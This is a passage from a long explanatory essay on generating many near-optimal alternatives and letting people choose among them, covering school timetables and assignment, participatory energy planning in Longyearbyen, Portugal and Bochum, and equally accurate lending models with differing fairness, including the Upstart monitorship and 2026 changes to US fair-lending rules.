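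Drossman and colleagues tested a related process with AI in place of both the researchers and the stakeholders. They simplified San Francisco's start-time problem to ten schools, which allows 59,049 timetables. One language model played a person with a hidden formula for scoring timetables, such as a principal who dislikes early starts, and another used optimisation software to propose timetables. Over nearly 3,500 conversations, the two models reached the highest-scoring timetable 65% of the time. When the simulated person tried to explain everything in one message, they reached it only 17% of the time.

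Each simulated person's preferences followed a fixed formula, so the improvement came from communicating those preferences better and is not evidence that people discover new ones. The software also had to satisfy only one person at a time. In a real district, a parent who wants one school to start at 8:40 and a transport manager who wants it to start at 7:50 can both explain their preferences perfectly and still disagree.

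### When the list itself is the problem

Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, argue that choosing among given options is not full participation. Their example is the school-assignment system that San Francisco decided to replace. Families ranked as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm used the rankings to assign children to schools. In theory, every family had the same options and an equal voice.

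Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and found that the options were not equal in practice. Researching schools took a lot of time, and a family without a car could not use a distant school that had no bus. White, well-off parents said their peers strongly preferred a small group of schools. A ranking also gave families no way to ask for a school that did not yet exist. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted strong programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, so that children could get a good education without leaving their communities. A parent who agreed could only rank the existing schools, and the algorithm would treat that ranking as a complete account of what the parent valued.

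They also argue that adding up individual preferences can defeat a shared goal. Even if every child had got into their family's first choice, San Francisco's schools would have remained heavily segregated. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), a longer study of the same system, similarly traces its failure to assumptions about how families would behave.

Whoever decides how the options differ has already made part of the choice. This objection applies to timetables as well as school rankings, even though everyone has to live with the same timetable. A Boston parent choosing among five timetables could not have chosen more buses or cheaper after-school care if all five assumed the same budget. San Francisco's spreadsheet partly solved this problem for the officials who used it, since they could add constraints and get new timetables, but it didn't help families who received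 the announcement in May.

Robertson and Salehi propose letting families state priorities, influence the rules and deliberate in public. Families could then raise values that no list of options includes, but this would take more of their time, and the families with the least time may have the most at stake. In Boston, even a survey had lower response rates at schools with more disadvantaged students. Robertson and Salehi recognise this problem and want participation to take little time and families to get help with obstacles such as transport and childcare.

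Winston-Salem, North Carolina, has tried to correct for unequal participation while redrawing 67 school boundaries for more than 50,000 students. In *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries*, Guan, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used over 8,000 survey responses to weight the objectives, and adjusted the weights for lower response rates in some groups. Residents therefore have influence before the computer draws a map, but they have to state their priorities without seeing how those priorities would affect their own street. The district also plans to let residents comment on draft maps, although its officials and the researchers decide which drafts the public will see.

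## Energy plans in Longyearbyen, Portugal and Bochum

Residents of Longyearbyen, an Arctic settlement, built energy plans by moving sliders. Unlike the people surveyed in Winston-Salem, they saw the effects as they went. A study of Portugal used favourite plans to guide a second search, but it simulated the people who picked them. At a university in Bochum, Germany, researchers asked staff, students and others what they wanted from the campus energy supply before generating any plans.

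MGA suits energy planning because very different systems can cost almost the same. In *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives*, Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) compared six studies of power and energy systems in Europe and the western United States. Allowing total cost to rise by 2% let wind capacity change by up to 47% of the cheapest plan's total renewable capacity, and solar capacity by up to 68%. Nobody can forecast the price of a solar panel in 2050 to within 2%, so the cheapest plan depends heavily on guesses. Models of Britain's past energy investments also show that real decisions departed far from the cheapest path, mostly because someone valued a feature of the system more than the money it cost.

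### Sliders in Longyearbyen

Longyearbyen, a settlement of about 2,500 people on the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard, used to run on local coal. Diesel shipped from the mainland now supplies its electricity and heating, according to Nordic Energy Research's *Building resilient energy systems in the Arctic*. The switch cut emissions but brought new problems with fuel supply, costs and long-term planning. Oskar Vågerö and three colleagues asked 126 residents to design a better energy system.

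The researchers first computed 56,050 feasible energy systems. That was too many to read through, so residents used sliders to set the mix of technologies and saw the effects of each mix on screen. They could also choose mixes that fell between the computed systems. Suppose one system has 10 megawatts of wind power and no solar, and another has 30 megawatts of solar and no wind. If the model allows blending, as with radiation doses, a system with 5 megawatts of wind and 15 of solar also works and costs no more than the average of the two.

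The choices constrain one another. In this example, a resident could give up wind or solar, but not both. Lombardi and colleagues warn that charts of each technology's possible range hide this, because readers can easily conclude that all the technologies with a minimum of zero could be dropped together. Sliders can prevent this mistake if moving one narrows the range of the others.

Each resident started from a random plan. If everyone had started from the cheapest plan, many might have treated it as a recommendation and stayed close to it, like the doctors who anchor on an algorithm's ranking. Random starts keep everyone from anchoring on the same plan, though people can still anchor on the one they were given.

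Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* that residents could say which effects mattered most to them but had no part in choosing which ones the researchers displayed. A resident with some other concern could still act on it by moving the sliders, but only if they knew how the technologies differed in that respect.

### Nearly double the cost, or 15% more

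Residents chose plans that cost far more than the cheapest one, but afterwards said they would accept only a much smaller extra cost.

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of the plans residents built | 81% | 91% |
| Extra cost residents later called acceptable | 26% | 15% |

The medians differ by a factor of six. At least half of the residents built plans that cost at least 91% more than necessary, and at least half of those who gave a figure named 15% or less. The average stated figure is higher than the median because some people named much larger amounts.

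Economists often trust people's choices more than their statements because choices have consequences for the chooser. That reasoning applies only weakly here, since nobody had to pay for the plan they chose on the screen.

The cost of the chosen plans is also biased upwards, because no plan can cost less than the cheapest one. Suppose two residents both want to spend 15% extra but handle the sliders clumsily. One overshoots by 40 points and ends at 55%. The other undershoots and stops at 0%, the lowest setting. Their plans cost 27.5% extra on average. In most measurements, careless errors cancel out over a large enough group, but here they make the group look more willing to pay than it is.

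Random starts can add to this bias, because most feasible plans cost well above the minimum. A resident who made only a few changes could finish with an expensive plan without having decided to spend the money. Comparing the cost of each resident's first and last plans would help show what they intended. If people typically began at 120% extra and finished at 91%, they were trying to save money, whereas if they began at 50%, they were paying for something they wanted.

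The stated figures have a different weakness, which is that a percentage alone doesn't show what the money would buy. Longyearbyen's residents answered after using the sliders, though, so they had some idea of what extra spending could achieve. The lower figure may be their correction of plans they had made without much thought for the cost. They may also have had different payers in mind. Someone can be happy for the settlement's energy system to cost nearly twice as much if the government covers most of it, and still refuse to pay more than 15% extra at home.

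Neither figure is a reliable price for what residents value. The plans are better evidence of what they wanted more of, though the percentages better indicate that many would object to paying for it. A next step would be to show each resident the cost of their plan, their stated limit, and the most similar plan within that limit, then ask them to choose again. If a resident still kept the expensive plan, that would be much stronger evidence than either figure.

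The choice of figure matters in practice because modellers have to set a slack. Lombardi and colleagues report that energy studies usually set it between 2% and 20%, and that pilot studies with real stakeholders support this range. The median limit that Longyearbyen residents stated falls within the range, but a search with 20% slack would have excluded the plans that at least half of them built.

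### Plans that differ in where things go

The Portuguese study uses SPORES, an algorithm that extends Hop, Skip and Jump (HSJ). Energy modellers had usually applied HSJ to national totals, so if one plan relied on wind, the next would use less wind. SPORES penalises each technology separately in each place, so it can find plans that keep the same total amount of wind power but put it in different regions, which is often what local opponents of a wind farm want.

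*What is redundant and what is not?* sets out the steps:

1. Find the cheapest feasible plan and call its cost C₀. All penalties start at zero.
2. For each technology i in each place j, increase the penalty w_ij by x_ij / m_ij. Here x_ij is the capacity in the latest plan and m_ij is the most that the place could hold.
3. Find the plan that minimises the sum of w_ij × x_ij over all technologies and places, subject to cost ≤ (1 + s) × C₀.
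4. Return to step 2 until there are enough plans.

Suppose the cheapest plan builds 10 gigawatts of wind power in the north, which has room for 20, and none in the south. Northern wind gets a penalty of 0.5 and southern wind gets none, so the next plan moves wind power south as far as the cost ceiling allows. If the search penalised all wind power equally, moving it south would not reduce the penalty.

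Because this search rarely reaches extreme plans, SPORES also runs others that minimise

a × Σ w_ij x_ij ± b × Σ x_kj

where the second sum is the total capacity of one chosen technology, k, across all places. With a plus sign, the search looks for varied plans that use as little of k as possible. With a minus sign, it looks for varied plans that use as much as possible. The numbers a and b set the balance between variety and the push to an extreme.

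The way the search is set up strongly affects which plans a reviewer sees. The same paper tested four rules for setting the penalties on a model of Europe's power system with 97 locations, and generated 210 plans with each rule at a slack of 10%. It then looked for plans that would suit someone who required them to avoid bioenergy and to have onshore wind farms at least 20% less concentrated than in the cheapest plan.

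Two of the four rules, including one based on the original HSJ, found no plan that avoided both burning biomass and crowding wind farms into a few regions. Anyone who saw only those rules' plans would have concluded that Europe had to do one or the other. The rule in step 2 found a plan that avoided both. So did a rule that set the penalties at random, just as random weights had found plant-only diets that HSJ missed. The random rule's plan, however, needed about three times as much onshore wind. When the researchers reduced the push to extremes to a tenth of its strength, none of the rules found a plan that avoided both.

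### Feeding favourites back into the search

The first search can miss what people want, but a second can use their reactions to the first. Lombardi and Pfenninger (2025) tried this in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, using a model of a carbon-neutral Portugal in 2050. SPORES first produced 260 plans that cost at most 10% more than the cheapest.

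In real use, people would browse these plans and pick favourites. Lombardi and Pfenninger had no participants and made up five preferences instead, which they considered plausible after interviews in Portugal for a related project:

- low energy imports
- no region with a large share of the onshore wind farms
- little new infrastructure overall
- little reliance on large, centrally planned projects
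- little use of hydrogen

For each preference they took the best-performing 10% of the plans and picked one at random to serve as the favourite.

The software never learns the reason for a choice. It compares the favourite with the average of all 260 plans and looks for technologies whose capacity differs from the average by more than 15%. Suppose the average plan has 10 gigawatts of offshore wind. If the favourite has 12, the software treats offshore wind as desired, but if the favourite has 11, it ignores the difference. The new search then minimises

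a × Σ w_ij x_ij + b × (undesired capacity) − c × (desired capacity)

under the same cost ceiling. The first term keeps the new plans different from one another, and the other two pull them towards the favourite. Lombardi and Pfenninger ran one search for each favourite and a sixth that combined all the features that did not contradict one another. Together these produced 270 plans.

They then scored every plan on all five preferences and added up the scores with equal weights. About 1% of the plans in the first set (about three plans) scored within 25% of the best plan found in either set, compared with 18% in the second (nearly 50). The new plans also offered better compromises. Among the high scorers in the first set, even the plan with the least concentrated wind farms put most onshore wind capacity in two regions. The second set had a high-scoring plan that spread the wind farms much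 more evenly and did about as well on the other four preferences.

These figures show that the software can find more plans like the ones it is given as favourites. They don't show that anyone in Portugal would choose the new plans, or that people who disagree would settle on one. Lombardi and Pfenninger say that having more compromise plans helps people reach consensus but doesn't guarantee it, and they call for a trial with real stakeholders.

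Their measure of consensus is also loose. Suppose each of the five preferences belongs to a different person and scores run from 0 to 1. A plan that scores 1 for four people and 0 for the fifth totals 4, which beats the 3.75 total of a plan that scores 0.75 for everyone. If 4 were the best total, a plan that scored 1 for three people and 0 for the other two would total 3 and still count as close to a consensus.

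The method can also infer the wrong preference from a choice. The second preference was for spreading onshore wind farms out, but the favourite plan that represented it happened to have little onshore wind and a lot of offshore wind. Because the software compared only national totals, it could not detect a preference about location and searched for plans with less onshore wind everywhere. The share of plans that satisfied this preference rose less than the shares for hydrogen and central planning, which correspond more directly to particular technologies. Lombardi and Pfenninger note that modellers could run the same comparison region by region.

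The second set served one preference less well than the first. Fewer of its plans kept new infrastructure low, because pushing technologies to high or low extremes tends to increase total construction. Lowering the threshold from 15% to 10% made the software target more features at once, which brought back most of the low-construction plans but reduced the number of plans that avoided central planning.

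With real people, the method could also neglect minorities, because it feeds back only the five most popular plans. If 90 of 100 residents divided evenly among five plans and the other ten all chose a sixth because it keeps turbines away from their village, each of the five would get 18 votes and the sixth would have no influence on the new search. The second set would then contain more plans that suit the majority and might contain none that suit the village.

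### Eleven rankings of 691 plans

Bochum's researchers had already found that a large set of plans can be hard to use. Esser, Finke, Bertsch and Löschel generated near-optimal energy plans for the city's university, which uses as much energy as about 12,000 German households and aims to eliminate its emissions by 2045. Slides from Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2025) list the stages of their process as contacting stakeholders, defining the problem, building the model, generating alternatives and communicating the findings. According to Bergup and colleagues, the stakeholders mainly made sure that the model matched the real campus. The stakeholders had difficulty interpreting the many plans it produced.

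Bergup and colleagues wanted the plans to differ in ways that stakeholders cared about, so they began by interviewing 16 people, including university managers, building staff, and representatives of students, staff, the state agency that owns the buildings, utility companies and a climate group. They turned the interviewees' objectives into 11 measures, such as running costs, exposure to changes in energy prices and the number of lorry deliveries to campus each year.

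For most measures they then identified "drivers", the technologies that raise it most, and "avoiders", which raise it least. To find plans with few lorry deliveries, for example, the software minimises the energy from pellet boilers and the biowaste plant, the only technologies that need deliveries. To find plans with many, it maximises the same quantity. When a measure has both groups, the software can also minimise

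(total from drivers) − (total from avoiders)

subject to the usual cost ceiling. Bergup and colleagues ran these searches at five slacks between 1% and 30%. They added 130 plans from a conventional search, which varied one technology at a time, and the cheapest plan. The total was 691, including some duplicates.

It is hard to tell how much the interviews improved the set of plans. The new searches covered a much wider range than the conventional one on investment costs, staffing, technical difficulty and use of campus land. For all four, however, the new searches varied how much equipment to install, while the conventional search varied only how much energy each technology produced. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this change, which a modeller could have made without the interviews. On most other measures, the conventional search already covered nearly the whole range, though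 the new plans were more evenly spread within it.

The stakeholders did not choose among the 691 plans. In a second round of interviews, 12 of the 16 described their preferences, and two of them answered jointly, which gave 11 sets of answers. A formula then ranked every plan for each set:

V = (Σ w_j v_j^γ)^(1/γ)

Here v_j is how well the plan does on measure j, from 0 to 1, and w_j is the weight the stakeholder gives to that measure. The exponent γ controls how far success on one measure can make up for failure on another. The formula has the same form as the p-means that Kim and colleagues used to combine the rewards of different groups, but it combines one person's concerns.

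At γ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. Most stakeholders rejected the trade-offs this implied, so Bergup and colleagues set γ to 0.2. Suppose two measures matter equally, and one plan scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other, while a second plan scores 0.45 on both. With a weighted sum, the uneven plan scores higher overall, 0.50 to 0.45. With γ at 0.2, the even plan scores higher, 0.45 to 0.34.

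The table shows what appeared in the best-ranked 10% of plans, or about 69 plans for each stakeholder.

| Part of the energy supply | Stakeholders' top-ranked plans |
|---|---|
| Deep geothermal plant and waste heat from the data centre | At full capacity in every plan for all 11 |
| Air-water heat pumps for cooling | In every plan for all 11, covering at least 56% of cooling |
| Biowaste plant, pellet boiler, groundwater heat pumps | In every plan for about eight; the others' plans sometimes omit them |
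| High-temperature heat pumps for heating | In no more than 10% of plans for two stakeholders, but heavily used in the first choice of two others |
| Biomethane boiler | Used far more in the plans of one stakeholder, who gave great weight to low investment costs |

The agreement on geothermal energy is useful to know about because the plant is expensive to build. Before the ranking, all 691 plans had only grid electricity in common. Much of the remaining conflict was about whether to produce heat from electricity or biomass. Two stakeholders who worried about price changes wanted to depend less on electricity, while several who stressed the environment were more willing to rely on it.

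People with similar rankings did not have similar jobs. A planner who invited a manager, a student and a technician to get different points of view might therefore have heard the same view from all three.

No plan was in the top 10% for all 11 stakeholders. That is a demanding test, since a plan would fail it even if ten stakeholders ranked it first and one ranked it 75th. Many plans also received nearly equal scores, so a large difference in rank could reflect a small difference in value. Bergup and colleagues suggest a joint workshop to look for compromises.

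The cheapest plan ranked between 50th and 200th, depending on the stakeholder. Bergup and colleagues take this as a sign that people will pay more to improve other things, and every stakeholder's stated preferences did favour dozens of more expensive plans. But for every stakeholder, the cheapest plan also ranked above at least 490 others, many of which the search had deliberately pushed to extremes. These stakeholders never had to pick a plan, so the ranking is further from an actual decision to pay than the sliders in Longyearbyen.

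### Who decides what counts as different

No computer can generate every plan, so someone has to choose which differences a search will look for. The Portuguese model can put wind farms in 18 regions. If each region could have only a lot of wind power or a little, there would be 262,144 combinations, or about a thousand for each of the 260 plans in the first set. The cost ceiling would rule out many of them, but adding solar power, batteries and hydrogen would create far more. The European test showed that the choice of differences can leave out a value even when feasible plans would serve it.

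| | Longyearbyen | Portugal | Bochum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People involved | 126 residents | None | 16 interviewed, 11 sets of preferences |
| Plans | Blends of 56,050 systems | 260, then 270 | 691 |
| How a favourite emerged | Residents moved sliders | Random pick from the top 10% on a made-up preference | A formula applied stated preferences |
| Who chose the measures | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers, from stakeholders' objectives |

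The Bochum researchers did the most to share this decision with stakeholders, but they still had to turn what people said into numbers, and they left some concerns out. Several stakeholders said a reliable energy supply was an important objective, but the model could not measure reliability. Others suggested storing heat or recovering it from a nearby wastewater plant, but the researchers excluded both options because they lacked data. One stakeholder gave no weight to energy diversity, reasoning that more kinds of equipment would require more staff.

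Another participant refused to weight the environmental measures, explaining that long professional experience made it hard to generalise from them. Bergup and colleagues later describe this person as one of two who gave the environment a relatively low weight. An objection to crude questions thus ended up looking like a lack of concern for the environment. A person looking at actual plans could have rejected the unsuitable ones without accepting the measures.

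Ranking the plans by formula solves the problem that Esser's stakeholders had, but it can hide the plans that best serve a value the formula leaves out. If the formula omits reliability, the most reliable plan could be ranked 300th, and a stakeholder who looks only at the top 69 will never see it. Showing people a few very different plans from their own top 69 would at least let them notice that something was missing, and the modellers could then search again. They could use the Portuguese method for this second search, though it can also miss what a person wants if the first set contains nothing close to it.

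Lombardi and colleagues describe five levels at which energy researchers can use MGA:

1. Admit that near-optimal alternatives exist and that the study has not looked for them.
2. Test important claims. A researcher who says that a country needs nuclear power, for example, can check how little of it a slightly more expensive plan could use.
3. Show how much the plans can vary.
4. Map the whole space of near-optimal plans for the most important variables.
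5. Design plans together with policymakers, industry and the public.

The second level takes little effort and would correct a common error, since studies often call a technology essential only because the cheapest plan includes it. But people outside the research team influence the search only at the fifth level, where their reactions can redirect it towards differences the modellers had not considered. Lombardi and colleagues say researchers now need to test this in a larger and more varied set of field trials.

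The five levels are partly modelled on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, which ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens gain. The five levels instead rank studies by how fully they use modelling to generate alternatives (MGA). A study can therefore reach the top level, with residents helping to design every plan, while a ministry or utility keeps the right to pick one plan or ignore them all.

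## Predictive models that are equally accurate but treat people differently

A lender choosing a predictive model has much the same freedom as a ministry choosing an energy plan. The model uses records of past loans to estimate how likely each applicant is to repay, and its developer usually aims for accuracy. Many models can be almost equally accurate on the same records, but the choice among them determines who gets a loan, and applicants seldom learn that there was a choice.

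The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to this in 2001 and named it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Can we Agree?* (2023) explains Breiman's point that near-optimal models trained for the same task may rely on different features. For example, one model might predict loan default from an applicant's debts and another from how often the applicant has changed jobs.

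The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues built a research programme on this observation. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), which Rudin wrote with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr, defines the Rashomon set as the models of a given kind that perform nearly as well on the training data as the best one. In the notation of *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024), slightly simplified, it is

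R(γ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + γ}

F is the family of models under consideration, L(f) is the loss of model f (such as the share of applicants it misclassifies), and L* is the lowest loss in the family. The slack γ is an absolute amount added to L*, not a percentage of it. If the best model misclassifies 20% of applicants and γ is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that misclassifies 21% or fewer.

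*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) traces the effect to noise. Whether people repay their loans depends partly on illnesses and job losses that lenders cannot predict from an application form, so data on past loans is not enough to identify one model as correct.

### Ann and Ben

Ten people apply for a loan, five from group A and five from group B. Four people in each group would repay. The lender can choose between two models.

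| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 8 | 8 |
| Loans that default | 1 | 1 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | Ben (group B) | Ann (group A) |
| Approved in group A | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Approved in group B | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Both models misjudge two people out of ten and make the same kinds of mistake, so a lender who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either. But group B's approval rate is 60% of group A's under Model 1 and equal to it under Model 2. The choice of model changes the decision for only two of the ten applicants, Ann and Ben.

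*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) counts two models as different only if they make different predictions. By that definition, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible ways to accept or reject ten applicants, and 45 of them make exactly two mistakes. Real models cannot produce all 45, because a model can treat two people differently only if its data about them differ. Breiman's sense of difference is also useful, because two models could make identical decisions even though only one of them considers which college an applicant attended, and some people would object to that model.

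### Searching for a less discriminatory model

American discrimination law gave lenders a reason to look for models like Model 2. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. A court asks whether the practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need.

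The simplest way to search is to train a model many times with different random choices, discard versions that are not accurate enough, and keep the one with the smallest gap between groups. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, using public datasets and three common types of model. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst versions, while accuracy almost always varied by less than five.

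Hays and colleagues also worked out when a firm can stop training more models. It stops when the expected reduction in the gap is worth less to it than the cost of training another model. If a firm has trained 60 models independently, the chance that the next one has a smaller gap than all of them is 1 in 61. If the smallest gap so far is 10 points, the next model can reduce it by at most 10 points, so the expected reduction is at most 10/61, or roughly 0.16 points. Hays and colleagues use a more cautious version of this bound because a firm decides when to stop after seeing its results. In their tests, training more than about 60 models reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point per extra model.

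Each sample had just 3,000 records, while lenders often have hundreds of thousands. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to vary less, so a real lender might gain less from retraining alone.

### The search at Upstart

Upstart runs an American lending platform. Its AI model helps partner banks and investors approve and price personal loans, partly using data about applicants' education. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that using education data could disadvantage borrowers of colour. They and Upstart appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

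Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes the search for alternative models in detail. Black applicants' approval rate was below the monitor's threshold for looking for alternatives, which was 90% of white applicants' rate. The monitor's team tried dropping different combinations of variables and changing the settings that control training. They ruled out models that would create a significant new disparity for another protected group.

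They also had to set a slack, the amount by which an alternative model's average error could exceed the existing model's. They chose 10 points on Upstart's confidential scale, which was the standard error of the existing model's average error when they measured it on different portions of the data. They reasoned that Upstart already accepted this much uncertainty whenever it used the model. Two alternative models stood out.

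| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Black applicants' approval rate relative to white applicants' | Higher | Higher still, at least 90% |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit estimates treat the existing model's predictions as correct, although the monitor knew they were not. Model 2 identified people who would default as well as the existing model did. Model 4 missed more of them but wrongly flagged fewer people who would repay. Someone who cares most about access to credit might choose Model 4, but someone worried about lending people money they cannot repay might not. The monitor did not recommend Model 4 because it exceeded the 10-point limit.

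The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the team finished its analysis. The team therefore never checked whether Model 2 predicted risk less accurately for any protected group, according to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 90% threshold for starting a search, but rejected the slack. Upstart compares two models on the same portions of data. If one portion contains many unpredictable borrowers, both models do badly on it, and the difference between them stays fairly steady. A difference of 4.8 points can therefore be real even when each model's own error varies by 10 points. The monitor replied that a real difference may still be too small to matter to the business.

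There is evidence for both positions. In a test with simplified models, an alternative was 8.9 points worse than the baseline on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The test was not entirely clean, because the team had used later data to choose which variables to drop. On the other hand, Upstart typically requires a new model to reduce the error by at least one point to justify the cost of switching, so 4.8 points is a lot by its own standard.

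The monitor warned that lenders may rarely adopt an alternative model if it must match the existing one's performance exactly. Developers have already tuned the existing model to do well on the chosen measure, so almost any alternative will look slightly worse. Relman Colfax found such losses common in practice, whereas Hays and colleagues found little conflict between accuracy and smaller gaps between groups. The disagreement is again about slack, meaning how much performance a lender may give up, and allowing none would leave Upstart with almost no alternatives.

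### The law in late 2026

The legal duty behind this search is now much weaker for ordinary consumer loans. In 1977 the Federal Reserve wrote disparate impact into Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the regulation, removed disparate impact in April 2026, effective 21 July. A credit discrimination claim under the new rule requires proof of intentional discrimination, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. On the CFPB's reading of the Act, a lender could keep Model 1 even if it knew about Model 2.

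Courts may not accept that reading (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit against the rule, seeking to overturn the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

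The CFPB's rule did not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, or state laws on disparate impact, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, as Smith (2026) reported in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

New Jersey has gone further than most by adopting a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. According to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the association says the rule makes lenders prove that no less discriminatory method would have worked. It also argues that the surest way to comply is to make race-conscious choices, which federal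 law forbids.

That argument applies to the search for alternatives. Model 2 can judge Ann and Ben without using race, but a lender who picks it because it approves more of group B has considered race in choosing the rule. One can reply that every applicant then faces the same rule, and that a lender who knows about the gap and keeps Model 1 has also made a choice with racial consequences. No judge had ruled on the association's claims when Romero wrote.

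### Letting people browse the models

Once a developer measures the gap between groups and minimises it, the gap is a modelled objective like any other. The search then protects only the kind of fairness the developer chose to measure.

Different measures of fairness can lead to different conclusions. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audits another financial technology company by comparing how profitable its loans to different groups are. If a lender charges one group more than its risk justifies, loans to that group should be more profitable. The audit found that loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other racial groups, and that loans to men were less profitable than loans to women. By this test, the company's prices were relatively favourable to Black borrowers and unfavourable to women. A search that only narrowed the racial gap in approvals could miss the problem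 for women.

Showing experts many models would let them act on concerns that nobody had measured. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) proposes choosing from the Rashomon set for properties such as fairness or monotonicity (for example, a higher income never lowers an applicant's score). Usually a data scientist shows an expert one model, hears an objection, changes the training and returns with another. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), by Rudin and colleagues, calls this the interaction bottleneck. Weekly meetings slowed work on school timetables in a similar way. An expert with the whole Rashomon set can look for a suitable model immediately.

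Two algorithms make this possible for simple models. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions about the applicant, and TreeFARMS finds every tree that scores well on a combination of accuracy and simplicity. A second algorithm does something similar for models that add up separate scores for a few features, such as income and debt. A loan officer could then rule out every tree with a question about college and compare the rest. The same collection is often still useful if the officer later prefers a different measure of accuracy, because the best models by one measure tend to be good by related ones.

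Finding the whole set takes far more computing than finding one optimum, and these algorithms do not cover complicated models like Upstart's. But a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. If many similar, complicated models all predict well, and every complicated model has a simple one close to it, then at least one of those simple models should also predict well.

Rudin and colleagues say that people can easily explore hundreds of millions of models if software organises them well. Stakeholders in Bochum had trouble with a large set of energy plans, so good organisation matters. Being able to explore a set doesn't mean people will choose well from it. Blinded comparisons like those in radiotherapy could test whether loan officers still prefer the models they picked, though a loan officer's satisfaction would be weak evidence of the applicants' satisfaction. Experts also don't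 have to settle on one model, and one experiment used a Rashomon set as a panel of advisers.

### Gains that disappear

The model with the smallest measured gap between groups may be fairer than the others, but its result is also partly due to chance. Suppose a lender trains 20 models that all have a true gap of 10 percentage points, and measures each with an independent error of about 2 points, which is typical for a test on 1,250 people from each group when half are approved. The lowest measurement will average about 6.3 points. The lender would report that it had cut the gap by more than a third, although the true gap would still be 10 points.

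If the true gaps also vary, with a standard deviation of 2 points around 10, the lowest measured gap will average 4.7 but the chosen model's true gap will average 7.4, so half of the apparent improvement is real. The calculation is the same as for a reviewer who misjudges options, with the test sample in place of the reviewer. A lender can correct for the overstatement by measuring the chosen model again on people it did not use in the search.

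Fresh data from the same year cannot show what will happen when the economy or the applicants change. The monitor's test on 2019 loans compared the models' accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a smaller racial gap would have lasted. Lenders also cannot observe whether the people they refused would have repaid, so if Ben never gets a loan, the records will never show that Model 1 was wrong about him.

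### Who gets to pick

A Rashomon set that contains a less discriminatory model usually contains more discriminatory ones too. A developer could choose one of those because it is more profitable and truthfully say that it is about as accurate as any other in the set.

Upstart's interests were mixed. It earns a fee for each loan that an applicant accepts, so both alternatives would have raised its direct revenue, while lenders and investors would have borne most of any losses. But Upstart argued that it depends on investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. It also developed a method that it considers better at finding fairer models but, citing operating costs, generally uses it only when a group's approval rate falls below 80% of the comparison group's. The monitor wanted Upstart to use it below 90%.

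The stopping rule from Hays and colleagues is a partial safeguard because it produces evidence that a firm can show to a court or an internal compliance team. But that evidence covers only the training procedure the firm chose. If the gap comes from a variable that every version of the model uses, the firm could retrain many times, find no improvement, and truthfully certify that further retraining would not help. An outsider who can ask the firm to remove that variable, as the monitor could, provides a stronger check.

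### Was Ann's refusal arbitrary?

If the lender picks Model 2, Ann can complain that an equally accurate model would have given her the loan. Nothing she did explains the lender's choice of model.

The lender could answer that Ben would have had the same complaint about Model 1, and that reducing the gap between groups is at least a reason for the choice. Using whichever model the computer happened to train first would be more arbitrary. That reason justifies the lender's policy, but it may not satisfy Ann, because it concerns the groups and not her ability to repay.

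One accurate model that accepts her is also not enough to support her complaint. Among the 45 ways to make two mistakes about the ten applicants, every applicant is accepted by at least nine, including the two who would default. Ann is accepted by 36. A person has a much better case if most of the equally accurate models would accept them than if only a few would, so lenders could record that share and have a loan officer review the close cases. If the choice were between Models 1 and 2, the officer would need to review only two files. With a very large Rashomon set, the models could disagree about nearly every file, and the lender would need to set a threshold for review.

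A lottery between the two models would give Ann and Ben an equal chance. That seems fairer to them as individuals, but it would bring back part of the gap between the groups, and whoever lost would still be refused only because of bad luck.

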